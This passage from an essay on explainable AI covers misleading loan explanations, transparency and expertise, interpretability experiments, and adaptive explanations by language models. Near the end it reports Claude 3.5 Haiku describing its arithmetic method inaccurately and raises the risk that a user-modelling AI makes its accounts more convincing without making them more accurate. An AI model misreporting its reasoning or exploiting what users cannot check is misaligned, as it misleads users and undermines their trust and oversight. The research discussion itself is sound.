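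Sometimes people can use a readable model instead of approximating a complex one. One of Páez's examples is a set of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which Benjamin Letham and colleagues published in 2015. The rules were about as accurate as some of the more complex models trained on the same data. Letham's team learned them directly from patients' records, so a hospital could use them to predict strokes without a complex model. This example supports Rudin's advice to use readable models for important decisions at least as well as it supports the use of approximations.

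A true statement can also mislead. "Your repayments were too high" fairly describes one reason the lender refused the applicant. But if she then cuts them from 700 to 500 euros, she will score 55 and the lender will refuse her again. The same words would be harmless in the case officer's notes, because the officer can see the score. So the writer of an explanation should ask whether it would lead this reader to do something the reader would avoid if they knew the omitted details.

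A more worrying possibility is that an explanation satisfies people but is untrue. Nyrup and Robinson consider a case adapted from Kitcher and Salmon, who used astrology to object to van Fraassen's theory of explanation. A program predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose of an explanation is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, then information about the stars would count as a good one.

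Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose, because people usually also want the story to be true. Giving patients and relatives only a coherent story would plausibly be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. However, they leave open the possibility that a dying patient may sometimes need a meaningful story more than an accurate one.

That may be right at a deathbed, but nobody should extend it to credit or hiring. Páez's test of successful use offers some protection, since a story about the stars would soon lead to wrong predictions about other patients. The test works less well when the false reason and the true one usually occur together. If a lender secretly rejected people for their postcodes but told them their repayments were too high, and people in those postcodes nearly always had high repayments, someone who believed the false reason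 would predict most decisions correctly. To expose the false reason, an auditor would need to find applicants with those postcodes and low repayments, or inspect the program.

### Experts who must satisfy non-experts

Fitting explanations to non-experts also raises Nguyen's worry that experts will come to act only on reasons the public can follow. That is why he calls transparency a form of surveillance. Transparency exposes corruption, but it also restricts people who are doing their jobs well.

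He extends the argument to reasons that depend on a community's shared experience. For example, a loan officer in a fishing town might know that crews earn little in winter but pay their debts every summer. Head office then asks her to justify each loan with reasons that anyone in the company can check on a form. The form has a box for monthly income but no place to record what locals know about the crews. After a while she starts refusing the crews in winter, and each refusal looks well justified.

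One reply is that experts can answer to other experts. A colleague who has worked in a fishing town could review the officer's decisions, and non-experts could check how many of her borrowers repaid, even if they cannot judge her reasons. This is an institutional explanation in Theunissen and Browning's sense, applied to a person. But it works only where outcomes are visible and arrive soon enough, and reviewers from the same trade may share its prejudices.

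Another reply is that some expert intuitions should be restricted. An officer who "just knows" which applicants are reliable may be responding to their accents. Asking her for reasons will not always reveal this, but it makes the habit harder to maintain. Nguyen agrees that transparency roots out bias and corruption. He concludes that people need both trust and transparency, and can have more of one only by giving up some of the other.

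The lender can reduce this problem by not judging decisions by the applicant's letter. The officer can approve a crew member's loan, record that seasonal income explains the low figure, and let a reviewer judge whether she was right. Nyrup and Robinson also point out that explainers can improve an audience's abilities instead of simplifying what they tell it. For example, head office could learn how fishing incomes work.

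### Whether people use a visible model well

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the intuition that people who can see how a model works will use it better. In four experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that adds up weighted features.

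In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features and either showed or hid its weights. The fifth group had no model. By design, the models' rounded predictions matched on nearly all the flats, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how it was presented. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

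People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing what their model would predict, so by this measure they understood it. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although participants would on average have done better to accept the model's predictions for ordinary flats.

Most surprisingly, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to a bad prediction than people who did not, even though they could have noticed the error from the weights. The model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it gave far too high a price for an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

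Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the flat itself. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model. Those who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In a fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that certain flats were unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

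This complicates the lesson of the pneumonia model, whose readable rules exposed a pattern that nobody had thought to test for. Specialists were studying that model to decide whether to use it, whereas the people estimating prices were not specialists and had a series of flats to get through. The same visible weight may help a reviewer who has a week but hinder a loan officer with a queue of files. A lender could ask its officers to assess each application before they see the score, and could flag unusual applications for them. The experiments cannot show whether this would work as well with trained staff and real money at stake.

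Training does not remove every problem either. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl reported hints from a case study that people's professional and educational backgrounds affected how understandable they found an explanation and how confident it made them. They and other colleagues followed up with *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), which compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots do the same task. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed the numbers behind its choices.

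Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. People without an AI background tended to take them as a sign of intelligence, while people with one thought the numbers would help diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they couldn't tell what the numbers meant. So a specialist's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is informative, even to specialists.

### Feeling informed and being informed

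In the first experiment on flat prices, people who saw the simple model's weights said they were more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, they did not follow the model more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had only asked people how they felt about the model, they would have missed that seeing the weights made people worse at catching its mistakes.

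Researchers often judge explanations by what people report. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, examines how explanations written by language models affect perceived understanding and perceived trust. These are worth measuring, because someone who finds an explanation baffling will probably not act on it. But more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and to find out whether readers understand a model, researchers have to set them a task with a right answer, such as predicting the model's next decision or spotting a wrong one.

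Results on such tasks have been disappointing. Páez describes an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues in which participants received advice from a system. Those who were also told what would have changed the advice were no better than those given no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the advice in new situations. People who saw the system's rules got better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice. In another study, maps that highlighted the important parts of an image gave people very little help in predicting how a network would label new images. Of 117 papers that evaluated explanations of what would have changed a result, only 36 included a study with users.

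Páez concludes that explaining a single case does not help people understand the model as a whole. This is a fair warning about letters like the applicant's, but they can still be useful. She wants to know whether the lender used the right figures and what she could change, and she can learn both without predicting how the lender would decide someone else's application. An officer who sees fifty applications a week does need to generalise, and a few good rules would help her more than fifty separate comparisons.

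### Explanations that adapt

A language model can write a separate explanation for each reader in seconds. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models fit an answer to a reader's education. They collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and asked GPT-4 to answer a sample of 400 for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Three participants read each answer without knowing its intended level and judged which level it suited, and the majority decided.

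Participants identified the intended level about 50 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Most answers seemed to be at high-school level, whatever the intended level. The researchers also searched the web for answers to 40 of the questions at each level, and participants judged 79 per cent of those correctly. GPT-4's answers got longer as the level rose, from an average of 4.6 sentences to 7.1 and then 8.5. But standard measures of reading difficulty overlapped heavily between levels, so the length of the answers had apparently changed more than their difficulty.

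In a separate study, people rated answers by whether they learned something new and could connect it to what they already knew. They found GPT-4's answers about 20 per cent less informative than answers from the web, and the gap was particularly large for people with high-school and graduate backgrounds.

The version of GPT-4 tested dates from June 2023, so current models may do considerably better. The comparison was also demanding, because the researchers had picked the web answers to suit each level. Education is the kind of label that Suresh and colleagues warn about, since a physicist with a doctorate may need an elementary account of mortgage law. Neither study tested whether readers could use the answers.

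A conversation can avoid the need for such labels, because the reader can say what she doesn't follow. In 2023, Dylan Slack and colleagues published TalkToModel, a program that lets people question a prediction model in ordinary language. It translates each question into a calculation, runs it on the model and reports the result. In a test on predicting disease, 73 per cent of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over a point-and-click display. People also answered the researchers' test questions more accurately with TalkToModel. In 2026, Nyrup and five colleagues revised explanatory pragmatism to cover interactive explanations, drawing on research into AI literacy, according to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*.

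Been Kim and colleagues go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), proposing that a language model should keep track of what its user knows and misunderstands, and use this to help the user understand the model itself. If someone has mentioned that they know nothing about gravitational waves, the model would adjust its later explanations accordingly. It could also offer clarifications the user had not thought to request. A more elaborate version might keep an organised record of everything the user has understood or found confusing.

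This would help with questions that people don't know to ask, but it would also give the model a record of what the user can't check. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 using the method children learn at school, when it had actually used a different one. A model that had detailed information about its user could make such an account clearer and more convincing without making it more accurate.

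The risk is smaller when the conversation is about a separate system whose calculations the program can run. If the refused applicant asks what would happen with repayments of 500 euros, the lender's assistant can put that figure into the formula and tell her she would score 55. It can then explain the result in words she understands, and anyone with the formula can check the number.
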